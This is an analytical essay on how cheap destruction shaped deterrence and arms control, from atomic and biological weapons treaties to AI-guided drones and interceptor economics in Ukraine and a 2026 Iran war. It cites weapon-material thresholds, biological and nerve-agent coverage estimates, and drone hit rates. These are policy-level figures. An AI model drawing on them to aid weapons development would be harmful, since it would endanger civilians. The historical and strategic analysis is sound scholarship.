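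The atomic bomb would have led to deterrence by punishment even if it had been no cheaper than conventional bombing for the same destruction. By Shockley's figure, flattening ten square miles with ordinary bombers cost about $65 million. If an atomic bomb that did the same damage had also cost $65 million, five hundred of them would have cost $32.5 billion, or 11% to 16% of what Brodie thought the United States had spent on the war. A great power could have afforded that, and its enemy would still have lost its cities in days.

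An attacker could not have afforded to lose nine bombs for every one that arrived. At $65 million each, the 5,000 bombs needed to deliver 500 would have cost $325 billion, more than the entire war. A defence that stopped 90% of bombers would therefore have been well worth building, but nobody had one. If defences stopped 30%, Vandenberg's figure, the attacker would have needed about 714 bombs, costing $46 billion. Air defence would have failed at either price per bomb, because it stopped too few bombers.

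Low cost made a much larger difference to the size of arsenals and to the New Look. If bombs had not been cheap, Oppenheimer's 20,000 would have cost $1.3 trillion, and no president would have turned to nuclear weapons to save money. Low cost also strengthened McNamara's case against missile defence. The Soviet Union might have paid a high price for extra warheads to keep its ability to retaliate, but the more each one cost, the less certain it is that it would have built them.

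If ordinary bombing instead became fifty times cheaper but each bomb was no more powerful, an air force could easily replace its losses, and a 10% loss rate would no longer stop it. Destroying a city would still take hundreds of flights, though, and destroying a country would take far longer. Its government would have time to evacuate people, improve its defences, attack the enemy's airfields or negotiate. Brodie thought the bomb's main effect was to concentrate violence in time, so that a war might last only a few days. He did not think the main effect was greater violence, since TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly.

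Retaliation also remained expensive after bombs became cheap. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1959 that a force able to strike back after a surprise attack was difficult and expensive to maintain. Its weapons had to survive, its commanders had to be able to give the order, and its bombers or missiles had to get past the enemy's defences. By 1967 the American retaliatory force included 1,000 underground missile launchers, another 656 on 41 submarines, and about 600 bombers, 40% of them always on high alert. McNamara claimed that his $4 billion light defence would, among other benefits, save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles in a heavy Soviet attack. If that had been its only purpose, it would have cost $13 million to $20 million per missile saved.

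### What a comparison has to match

These consequences also depended on who could make the bomb. The United States had spent $1.24 billion on manufacturing plants before it used a bomb. Only four places were known to have substantial deposits of concentrated uranium, the material the plants needed. *One World or None* included estimates that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs within about five years, but in 1953 Oppenheimer still counted only three countries in the race. The low unit cost mainly helped the few governments that could pay for the plants.

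So few countries made nuclear weapons that a victim could expect to know whom to punish. Brodie thought the idea of an unidentified attacker almost too preposterous to answer, because there were only two or three great powers and a major attack would follow obvious hostility. The physicist Edward Condon was less confident, and warned in *One World or None* that a saboteur could hide a bomb under the counter of a candy store. Brodie considered a bomb's mechanism too heavy and complicated to fit in a suitcase. He accepted that agents might smuggle in two or three bombs, but expected the police to find the fourth or fifth and expose the plan.

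The damage also has to be so great that no achievable defence can reduce it to a tolerable level. One atomic bomb could ruin a city, so even a defence that stopped 96% of an attack could fail. If each hit destroys only a house or a vehicle, the same defence might succeed, and the defender may have months or years to adapt.

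## How did cheap destruction change arms control before AI?

Governments tried to limit the atomic bomb as well as preparing to retaliate with it. In his introduction to the 1946 volume by Brodie and colleagues, Frederick Dunn, the director of Brodie's institute at Yale, explained why limits would be hard to agree on. With no world government to impose a ban, states would have to accept one voluntarily. But a state that secretly kept making bombs could then dictate to those that had stopped, and its advantage would grow as more states complied. A country that hides 20 bombs gains almost nothing if it and nine others already have 500 each, but it could become the most powerful country in the world if the other nine have none.

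Dunn's other dilemma was that international action might come too late. People increasingly looked to it because no state could be sure of stopping an atomic attack by itself. Before the age of air power, an aggressor's intentions became clear fairly long before it could attack in full force. Atomic bombs threatened to cut that time almost to zero. A country that waited for an international agency to decide on a response would probably lose its cities first.

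Dunn reviewed the ways states had made each other keep promises, including hostages, oaths and the occupation of territory. He thought only inspection might work for atomic weapons, and that it would have to be practically infallible. Every state would also have to believe that it was, because a suspicious state might start making bombs as a precaution. The closest precedent was the international control of narcotics, where inspectors had exposed some violations but had hardly any success when a national government condoned them.

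### The plan to own the uranium

In March 1946 a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed international control of atomic energy. The board, whose most influential scientist was Oppenheimer, reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on the fact that nobody can make an atomic bomb without uranium, thorium or materials produced from them. An international authority would own the uranium and thorium mines and run every plant able to produce bomb material. Countries could still do research and operate less dangerous reactors under licence.

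Three months earlier, Oppenheimer had suggested something milder. In Ptak's transcript, he told senators that if the United States agreed not to arm but wanted to keep its plants, it should open them completely to the other powers. The board decided that inspecting national plants would not be enough. If those plants handled enough material for 1,000 bombs a year and inspectors could not account for 1% of it, the missing material would be enough for ten bombs. International ownership would make inspection simpler, because any national government that ran a uranium mine or a separation plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever purpose it gave.

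The plan also addressed the problem of time by having the authority spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know before it had made any bombs, and its rivals could turn to the plants on their own territory.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

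Historians still disagree about whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. The Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, and Baruch was asking it to stop while the United States still had a monopoly. Dunn had warned that states could expect little from arms limits that conflicted with a leading power's basic policies. The plan therefore failed before anyone could test whether controlling the material would work.

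### Why non-proliferation was more workable

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to acquire any and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

The agency's inspectors can do this largely by counting. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a country might be able to make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium or from highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a country needs at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to get 25 kilograms of the isotope, and in practice more. It also needs an enrichment plant to concentrate the isotope. To make plutonium, it needs a reactor, and a chemical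 plant to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel.

Uranium ore proved more plentiful than people expected in 1946, but enriched uranium and plutonium remained scarce because few countries could make them. A survey from the late 1970s by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treated the spread of nuclear weapons mainly as a problem of the fuel cycle. It discussed the dispute over using plutonium as a civilian fuel, stricter safeguards, and the export guidelines that the main suppliers of nuclear technology had agreed on.

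A country's first nuclear bomb remained very expensive, even when later ones were cheap, and most of the money went on plants that inspectors could look for. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now.

Controls on material only partly explain why nuclear weapons did not spread further. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described non-proliferation policy as a mixture of obstacles, disincentives, rewards and international norms. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs. The controls sometimes failed. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

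### Meselson's argument against a cheap weapon

Biological weapons looked like a way to avoid the high cost of nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, a subject he knew nothing about, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. At Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory, a colonel showed him a building about seven stories high with fake windows and said the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson told this story at age 94 in Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*.

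Meselson thought this was a reason to stop. The United States was already one of the few countries with strategic weapons and could afford as many as it wanted. He wanted such weapons to stay "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". Most countries can't afford a strategic weapon that costs $10 billion, but if it costs $10 million, nearly every country can have one, and the United States gains little destructive power that it did not already have.

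Meselson misdated at least one proposal in the interview, placing it under President Reagan when it came years earlier, so his memory alone would be weak evidence of what he argued in the 1960s. But the Harvard Crimson recorded a similar argument at the time, in *Meselson Says US Policy Spurs Propagation* (1966). Meselson said that the United States was spending about $200 million a year on developing chemical and biological weapons, and that it should spread "a disdain" for such research. He also thought defenders would struggle to protect people by countering one organism at a time, because an attacker could develop an almost unlimited number.

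Meselson made the strategic argument most directly in *CB weapons* (1969). Nuclear powers could already kill whole populations, he argued, so they did not need lethal germs, and their "overriding interest" was to keep other countries from acquiring them. Senators met in closed session that April "to be educated" by him on the subject, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). In his testimony, published in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he told them that biological weapons had advantages for poor and small countries without nuclear weapons but none for nuclear powers.

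He used nerve gas to show how a light, powerful weapon could also help guerrillas. Guerrillas often know where government troops are, while the government less often knows where the guerrillas are. Mortar shells filled with nerve gas would therefore be worth more to the guerrillas, even if both sides had them.

Meselson's argument depends on other countries following the example of the United States. American research would lower their development costs, because they could copy what worked and skip what did not. American weapons would also make it easier for other governments to justify their own. But a government already determined to build biological weapons might see an American ban as an opportunity.

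### Did germs cost a dollar per square kilometre?

Writers often cite a list of prices from 1969 to argue that biological weapons are cheap. SpaceWar's *Global urban threats* gives the cost of a large attack on civilians as $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. It links the figures to a United Nations study but doesn't name the document. Longer versions of the list put nuclear weapons at $800 and nerve gas at $600, so SpaceWar may have merged two entries.

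In 1969 the UN published a study of chemical and biological weapons by 14 experts, each from a different country. Its chapter on costs gives no price per square kilometre. The experts called comparisons between classes of weapon hazardous and often futile, because a military commander wants to achieve a particular purpose and cannot measure success by area or casualties alone. They concluded that chemical and biological weapons were "not a cheap substitute" for other kinds, since a country would have to pay for them on top of its conventional forces.

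Even the figure for conventional weapons is implausible. Shockley's estimate of $6.5 million per square mile is about $2.5 million per square kilometre, more than a thousand times the $2,000 on the list. At Oppenheimer's price of $10 a pound, $2,000 would deliver 200 pounds of explosive, far too little to devastate a square kilometre. The list's figure may be for casualties among people in the open, while Shockley's was for the destruction of buildings, but that difference hardly explains so large a gap.

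The figure of $1 per square kilometre for germs must leave out most of the cost. The UN experts wrote that a single aircraft could spread a biological agent over as much as 100,000 square kilometres, though the area where it remained infectious might be much smaller. An attack on the full area would cost $100,000 at that rate, which might pay for the agent and the flight but not for laboratories, trials or the aircraft. The New Zealand Press Association's *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, which reported on the study when it came out, put the investment needed for biological weapons at $1 billion to $5 billion over several years. An attacker would have to cover a billion square kilometres, about twice the surface of the Earth, to bring even a $1 billion investment down to $1 per square kilometre.

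The same press report gave the investment for nuclear weapons as $5 billion to $10 billion, so a biological programme would cost from a tenth as much as a nuclear one to about the same. This saving is much smaller than the list implies, but it could still matter to a country with no nuclear weapons.

The damage is at least as uncertain as the cost. Meselson thought a light bomber carrying anthrax could kill a high proportion of people over hundreds of square miles. In his Senate testimony, he said one aircraft could attack many thousands of square miles if the weapons came close to their potential efficiency. He doubted anyone could know whether they would, because air conditions, the survival of the germs and people's resistance to infection varied so much. An attack meant to kill might kill very few people or start an unplanned epidemic.

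Proliferation depends more on the cost of a crude programme than on the price per square kilometre. The UN experts believed that a sophisticated arsenal would be very costly, but that any developing country could acquire a limited one. Meselson called the weapons cheap and the UN experts did not, but both favoured a ban.

### Nixon's renunciation

Meselson reached the White House through Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard. According to Statecraft, they ran into each other at Boston's airport after Richard Nixon named Kissinger national security adviser. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it to Nixon and later said it had made a big impression.

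In November 1969 Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme and renounced the first use of chemical weapons, but kept chemical weapons for retaliation. An interagency report from that month, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), helps to explain why he treated the two differently. According to the report, the Soviet Union would not start using chemical weapons in a conventional war against an opponent that could retaliate in kind. Biological weapons seemed to offer no comparable benefit, because the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation.

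Biological weapons also had little appeal on a battlefield. Victims would not fall ill for days, so germs could not stop an advancing army, and the disease might spread to the attacker's own troops. In a nuclear war, biological weapons could not damage enemy missiles. Nixon therefore lost little by giving them up. He could also expect political credit at a time when critics were attacking the use of tear gas in Vietnam and the army's nerve gas had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah.

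Nixon's decision on toxins, poisons that living things produce, suggests that his reputation mattered to him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep toxin weapons however they were made, the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Kissinger proposed to keep those that chemists could synthesise. Nixon renounced them all. Meselson says Kissinger told him afterwards that the only part of Meselson's paper that had mattered to the president was a section on presidential authority and credibility. In that section, Meselson borrowed a newspaper editorial's question of how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism".

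It is unclear how much the argument about cheapness influenced Nixon. It reached Kissinger, and Meselson considered it unbeatable, but most of the evidence for its influence comes from Meselson himself. Doubts about the weapons' military value could have led to the same decision. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons even though they also cost little per square mile. But nuclear weapons were expensive to start making, whereas Meselson's argument applied to a weapon that poorer countries could afford to start making.

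### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a month before the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The convention, which grew out of a British draft, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allowed work on germs for peaceful or protective purposes. It did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

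The United States could accept this because Dunn's first dilemma was less severe for a nuclear power. If the Soviet Union secretly kept biological weapons, it could kill enormous numbers of Americans, but it could not prevent a nuclear response. Meselson told the Senate that a biological attack on a nuclear power would be "absolutely lunatic". Senator Stuart Symington asked how the victim would know whom to retaliate against. Meselson admitted the victim might not know, but said an attacker could never be confident of escaping blame.

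The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian research, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first considered this explanation plausible, but he later helped lead the investigation that traced the deaths to the facility. Western governments did not understand the scale of the programme until Soviet scientists defected, beginning in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a violation in 1992.

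This history counts against Meselson's claim that a nuclear power had no use for biological weapons, since Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. It also casts doubt on the idea that a large programme would be cheap. But his main concern was that the weapons would spread to poorer countries, and the Soviet programme does not show that he was wrong about that. The convention may have helped discourage those countries, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' military drawbacks.

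Iraq had both nuclear and biological weapons programmes, which allows a comparison within one country. It had signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, and Air & Space Forces Magazine dates its biological programme to 1986. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN and IAEA inspectors had unusually broad powers to search the country. Within months they uncovered its uranium enrichment programme, which regular inspections had missed before the war. But Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995, and it had disguised its main production site as an animal feed factory.

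Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States withdrew its support. American officials said the proposed measures would not catch cheats and could expose secrets. Statecraft records Meselson's view that the drug industry's trade association had opposed visits without asking the companies. Roy Vagelos, a former head of Merck, told Meselson he would have welcomed inspectors to its factories, because competitors could learn little there that patents did not protect. But he would not have let them into research laboratories, where a small weapons programme could be hidden.

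### What inspectors can count

Biological weapons require no scarce material like enriched uranium that inspectors can track. Bacteria multiply about a millionfold in twenty doublings, so an inventory accurate to the gram may be meaningless the next day. The United Nations experts noted that factories for vaccines, drugs and fermentation could be adapted to make biological agents. A country could therefore comply fully with the convention until a security crisis began, then convert its factories. UNIDIR (2000), the UN's disarmament research institute, considered the mass transfer of civilian technology to military use in such a crisis one of the convention's greatest challenges.

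Inspectors can sometimes find indirect evidence of a weapons programme. In Iraq, they asked about tonnes of imported nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than the country's hospitals needed. This worked because Iraq had bought so much at once and inspectors could demand its records. A smaller programme might need no more nutrient than an ordinary factory does.

Inspection for chemical weapons is possible even though many of their ingredients are common and have peaceful uses. The UN experts reported that some countries produced more than 100,000 tons a year of phosgene, a poison gas that is also an ingredient of plastics. But they estimated that an attacker would need 250 tons of nerve gas, carried by 15 or 16 bombers, to contaminate a city of 1,000 square kilometres. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires countries to declare important chemicals and let inspectors visit factories.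 Meselson says that Monsanto and DuPont each lent a specialist to help work out the procedures. Chemical inspectors have less to check than nuclear inspectors do, but they can still check industrial plants and large quantities of chemicals.

The low cost of producing a weapon can give a powerful country good reason to ban it, but can also make the ban harder to enforce. More groups could violate it, and each could use smaller, more ordinary facilities. Whether inspectors can catch them depends on what production requires. A treaty can focus on a scarce material or distinctive plant if every producer needs one, but if the ingredients are common and the equipment has many peaceful uses, inspectors have to judge what the people running a laboratory or factory intend to do.

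New technology can also weaken a check that once worked. The wartime plants for enriching uranium were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, need much less space and power. They are still difficult to build, but they are easier to hide, and a plant that looks like an ordinary industrial building can now produce the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA worries about.

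## Have cheap drones and AI guidance made air defence unaffordable?

Unlike a weapon that needs enriched uranium, an attack drone can be built with engines, cameras and circuit boards from ordinary suppliers. Russia has kept buying these parts despite sanctions. It launched more than 6,000 drones at Ukraine in each of October and November 2026, and Ukraine stopped about three-quarters of them in October and 82% in November.

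Ukraine can afford to defend itself against cheap drones when interceptors costing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars shoot down most of them. No country could afford to do this with Patriots, American air defence missiles that cost up to $4 million each, and a rich defender would run out of Patriots well before it ran out of money. AI guidance has made some drones several times more cost-effective, but most of the fall in cost came from cheap parts.

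### What cheap parts achieved without AI

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia now builds as the Geran-2. It can fly about 2,000 kilometres, and the basic version finds its target by satellite navigation. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* puts its price at $20,000 to $50,000, though other estimates reach $80,000.

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by Neil Hollenbeck and colleagues, used Ukrainian air force records of more than 19,000 drones and missiles that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. At an assumed $35,000 per Shahed, with about one in ten reaching its target, Russia spent roughly $350,000 per target struck. The Kh-22 cruise missile got through about 95% of the time but cost around $1 million per target. The Shahed therefore cost about a third as much per target, and perhaps less, because the records included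 decoys in the Shahed count, which lowered the apparent hit rate.

The comparison reverses when measured by cost per pound of explosive. A Shahed carries about 110 pounds and a Kh-22 about 2,200, so Russia paid roughly $3,200 per pound delivered by drone and $450 by missile. Oppenheimer's figure of $10 a pound for wartime bombing is about $130 in 2014 dollars. Drones save money only when a small charge in the right place is enough. A hundred pounds can wreck a transformer, but most other weapons would be better for flattening a city district.

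Cheap parts saved more money at the front, without AI. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target by video feed. If it costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. An American Javelin anti-tank missile costs roughly $200,000, so the drone would be 60 times cheaper per hit even if every Javelin hit. However, an FPV drone carries a much smaller explosive charge. If destroying a tank took six drone hits but only one Javelin, the drones would be ten times cheaper.

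### What AI guidance adds

FPV drones can miss when jamming or hills block the radio link. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about these problems for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

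The usual remedy is a guidance module that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it, with or without a radio link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes one of these modules, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100.

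Bondar's interviewees said that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. They estimated that skilled pilots without AI succeed 30–50% of the time. The table uses the midpoint of each range and assumed prices of $500 for the drone and $75 for the module.

| Drone | Hit rate | Price | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no AI | 15% | $500 | $3,333 |
| Skilled pilot, no AI | 40% | $500 | $1,250 |
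| AI guidance | 75% | $575 | $767 |

AI guidance cuts the cost per hit by a factor of about 4.3 for a typical pilot and 1.6 for a skilled one. Bondar's ranges give a factor of 3 to 7 for the typical pilot. Adding $500 per flight for the crew would raise the 4.3 estimate only to 4.7. Even if every guided drone hit, the factor would be about 6, far short of 100.

These hit rates come from interviews rather than trials. Bondar found that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the modules. The figures would overstate AI's performance if they left out drones that crashed before the pilot found a target. A hit means coming within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

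AI guidance that is better at recognising a target's weak points could increase the damage per hit (D in the formula for k). Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese-made dataset for training a model to pick out the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. If an attacker could reliably blind a warship with a small charge, the hit rate alone would understate the attacker's gain.

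AI guidance also makes pilots easier to find, because soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. But they still fly most drones one at a time. Bondar found only small experiments with true swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described the AI in both sides' drones as limited. In March 2026, military AI in Ukraine still mainly kept a person in the loop, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026). Having one person supervise many drones would save a lot on crews, but that has not happened yet.

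Only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones the Ukrainian military bought in 2024 were AI-guided. Bondar estimated that it wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) called this change "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", but if half of a fixed number of drones became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of only 2 to 2.5.

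Long-range drones have less to gain from guidance in the last kilometre, because defenders shoot many of them down and a better camera does not prevent that. AI helps them more with navigation on the way to the target. Some Ukrainian long-range drones compare camera images with stored satellite images, so they can cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide without satellite signals. But long-range missions still require detailed planning by people. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against oil refineries, told Bondar that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, and that route planners must allow for the wind and pipes near the target.

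### When a $4 million missile is worth firing

For a single engagement, firing is worthwhile if:

c < p × V

Here c is the cost of the interceptor, p is its chance of destroying the drone, and V is the damage expected if the drone is not stopped. The drone's price does not appear, so a $4 million Patriot with a 90% chance of success is worth firing to prevent more than about $4.4 million of damage, whether the drone cost $500 or $500,000.

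Rumbaugh objects to headlines about missile prices for this reason, although he does not write it as a formula. He also describes the risk of relying on a cheaper weapon. When a cruise missile approached the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea, the ship shot it down with a 20-millimetre gun. The rounds probably cost less than the missile, but using the gun meant letting the missile come within a mile of the ship. A longer-range interceptor would have left time for a second attempt.

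Cheap interceptors can be more reliable than expensive ones if the defender has time for several attempts. If an interceptor drone costs $2,500 and succeeds half the time, four of them have a 94% chance of stopping the target, for at most $10,000. A single Patriot missile with a 90% success rate would be less reliable. This calculation assumes that the defender can launch all four drones in time and that one miss does not make another more likely. Those assumptions often fail against a fast target or in bad weather.

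In a long campaign, the defender must also count what it gives up by firing. Suppose that firing a Patriot today creates a 20% chance that a ballistic missile will later get through and do $100 million of damage. That adds $20 million to the Patriot's $4 million price, so the drone would have to threaten almost $27 million of damage to justify the shot. The drone's price now matters indirectly, because an attacker with cheap drones can force this choice every night.

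### The cost of stopping one more drone

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, reported that shooting down one Russian jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the interceptor. A $4 million Patriot interceptor costs 114 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed drone.

According to Delo.ua's *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие*, the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, cost about $2,500, but the purchase price is only part of the cost of each kill. In the article's example, a unit uses 200 interceptors to destroy 100 jet drones and spends another $400,000 on radar, crews and maintenance, which adds $4,000 per kill. With the same overhead, a kill that takes two Stings would cost $9,000, about a quarter of the price of the Shahed destroyed.

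Ukraine is developing faster weapons against jet drones, which can outrun the Sting. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros para contrarrestar los drones a reacción* (2026) reports that two of these weapons have a target cost of $20,000 to $25,000 per launch, compared with $35,000 for APKWS, a small laser-guided rocket, and about $500,000 for the AIM-9X missile.

The next table gives the cost-exchange ratio for each option, based on two shots per kill and $4,000 of overhead for the cheaper weapons. The figures for the AIM-9X and Patriot are based on one shot and no overhead, which favours them. Nobody outside Russia knows the price of a jet drone. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) cites estimates of several times the older model's price, so the last column uses three times that price, or $105,000.

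| Weapon | Defender's cost per kill | Ratio against a $35,000 Shahed | Ratio against a $105,000 jet drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting, $2,500 | $9,000 | 0.26 | Too slow |
| Faster interceptor drone, $10,000 | $24,000 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Small missile, $20,000 | $44,000 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| APKWS rocket, $35,000 | $74,000 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| AIM-9X, $500,000 | $500,000 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Patriot, $4 million | $4 million | 114 | 38 |

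Interceptor drones bring the ratio below 1 against both kinds of target, which favours the defender, if the faster drones really cost $10,000 and hit half the time. Cheap decoys would raise it again. If Russia could make a $3,500 decoy that looked like a Shahed on radar, using two Stings on it would give a ratio of 2.6.

Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October 2026 and Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of them, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. At $24,000 per kill, destroying them would have cost about $117 million. The drones Russia launched would have cost it $227 million even at the old price of $35,000 each, and many were jet-powered. Destroying the same number with one Patriot missile each would have cost $19 billion and used more than twice as many missiles as the United States had at the start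 of the year.

Air raid alerts may cost Ukraine more than interception does, because shops, restaurants, bridges and government buildings close during them. Ukraine's economy minister claimed that the country loses $45 million for each hour that businesses stop, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones*. At that rate, less than three hours of alerts cost as much as the $117 million interception bill. Businesses close even if every drone is shot down, so an attacker can do economic damage with drones it expects to lose.

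### How the Iran war emptied the stocks

The United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In 39 days it fired 1,060 to 1,430 of them, or 45% to 61%, according to a CSIS estimate cited by the International Institute for Strategic Studies and reported in *Media Monitor* (2026). At $4 million each, the interceptors it fired cost $4.2 billion to $5.7 billion, which the United States could easily afford.

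The United States could not quickly replace the Patriot missiles it fired. American forces used about 27 to 37 a day, while factories were making 48 of the PAC-3 type a month when Hollenbeck and colleagues wrote. At that rate, replacing the missiles would take about two years, and other countries want them too. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* gives an average delivery time of three and a half years for a new PAC-3 order. A think tank estimated that the Patriot stock had fallen by some 65% by late July, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026).

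Cheap drones are only partly to blame for the interceptor shortage. The United States also fired 190 to 290 THAAD interceptors, more than half of a stock of about 360. THAAD is designed to stop ballistic missiles near the end of their flight and has no role against Shahed drones. Patriots can hit drones and aircraft but are needed most against missiles. The shortage also began before the war. In December 2025 General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, warned that supplies would stay strategically low until 2030. Officials told CBS News that his assessment reflected transfers to Ukraine, the defence of Israel and weak industrial capacity.

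The shortage still affects deterrence elsewhere, because the United States would need the same interceptors in a war with China. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) calls the years until stocks recover a "window of vulnerability". An opponent could therefore use drones to exhaust a defence before firing missiles. Hollenbeck and colleagues observed Russia doing something similar on a smaller scale: its Shaheds cluttered radar screens and forced Ukrainian commanders to decide where to use their best interceptors.

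Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has since claimed that the United States has "flipped the cost curve" in drone warfare. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* quotes him and agrees that firing a PAC-3 at a $500 drone is unsustainable. But it warns that a military that chose all its air defences by cost ratio would neglect the expensive interceptors it needs against harder targets. Stings, for example, cannot stop a ballistic missile. Cheap interceptors help most by saving the expensive ones for the targets that require them.

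### Guns, jamming and lasers

Bullets and shells cost far less than missiles, and Ukraine used heavy machine guns on trucks to shoot down many early Shaheds. The gun crews need to be near the drone's path and have time to aim. Jet drones can cut that time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). They can also fly at around 29,000 feet, well out of a machine gun's reach. War on the Rocks gives about 6,500 feet for the propeller-driven type.

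Jamming is cheaper still, since a jammer uses no ammunition. It can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, or feed a false position to a drone that relies on satellite navigation. Portable Russian jammers protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle. Jamming can also disrupt the defender's own drones, as Ukrainian commanders have found.

AI guidance weakens jamming in particular. A drone that locks onto its target from a kilometre away no longer needs instructions by the time it reaches the jammer. Some drones can also hold their height, speed and direction through a jammed area until the pilot regains control. Others trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to block, but the fibre's length limits their range. Jamming still works against cheaper drones and can stop a pilot from finding a target. When jamming fails, the defender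 has to destroy the drone physically, which costs more.

Lasers could in principle bring the cost per shot close to zero. The British government has said that DragonFire, its experimental laser, costs less than £10 to fire. But nobody has yet shown that lasers can shoot down a large share of incoming drones over a long campaign, and *Drone Saturation* recommends testing high-energy lasers in Ukraine.

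The price of a shot also excludes almost all of the defender's costs. If a laser system costs $30 million and destroys 3,000 drones during its life, each kill costs $10,000, but if only 30 drones ever fly within range, each kill costs $1 million. Lasers need a clear line of sight, are weakened by cloud and dust, and must hold the beam on one drone at a time. They are most useful around places that the enemy attacks constantly, such as a power station. Covering a front of 1,000 kilometres would take a great many lasers, much as Nike-Zeus needed interceptors in every defended area.

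### Interceptor drones and the jet drones that outran them

Ukraine's most successful cheap defence also uses AI. Meduza describes electric interceptor drones connected to radars, cameras and acoustic sensors that recognise a Shahed by the sound of its engine. Machine vision guides the interceptor in the last stage of its flight, which raises the hit rate and reduces the skill the operator needs. AI gives the defender the same kind of improvement here that it gives an attacker using an FPV drone.

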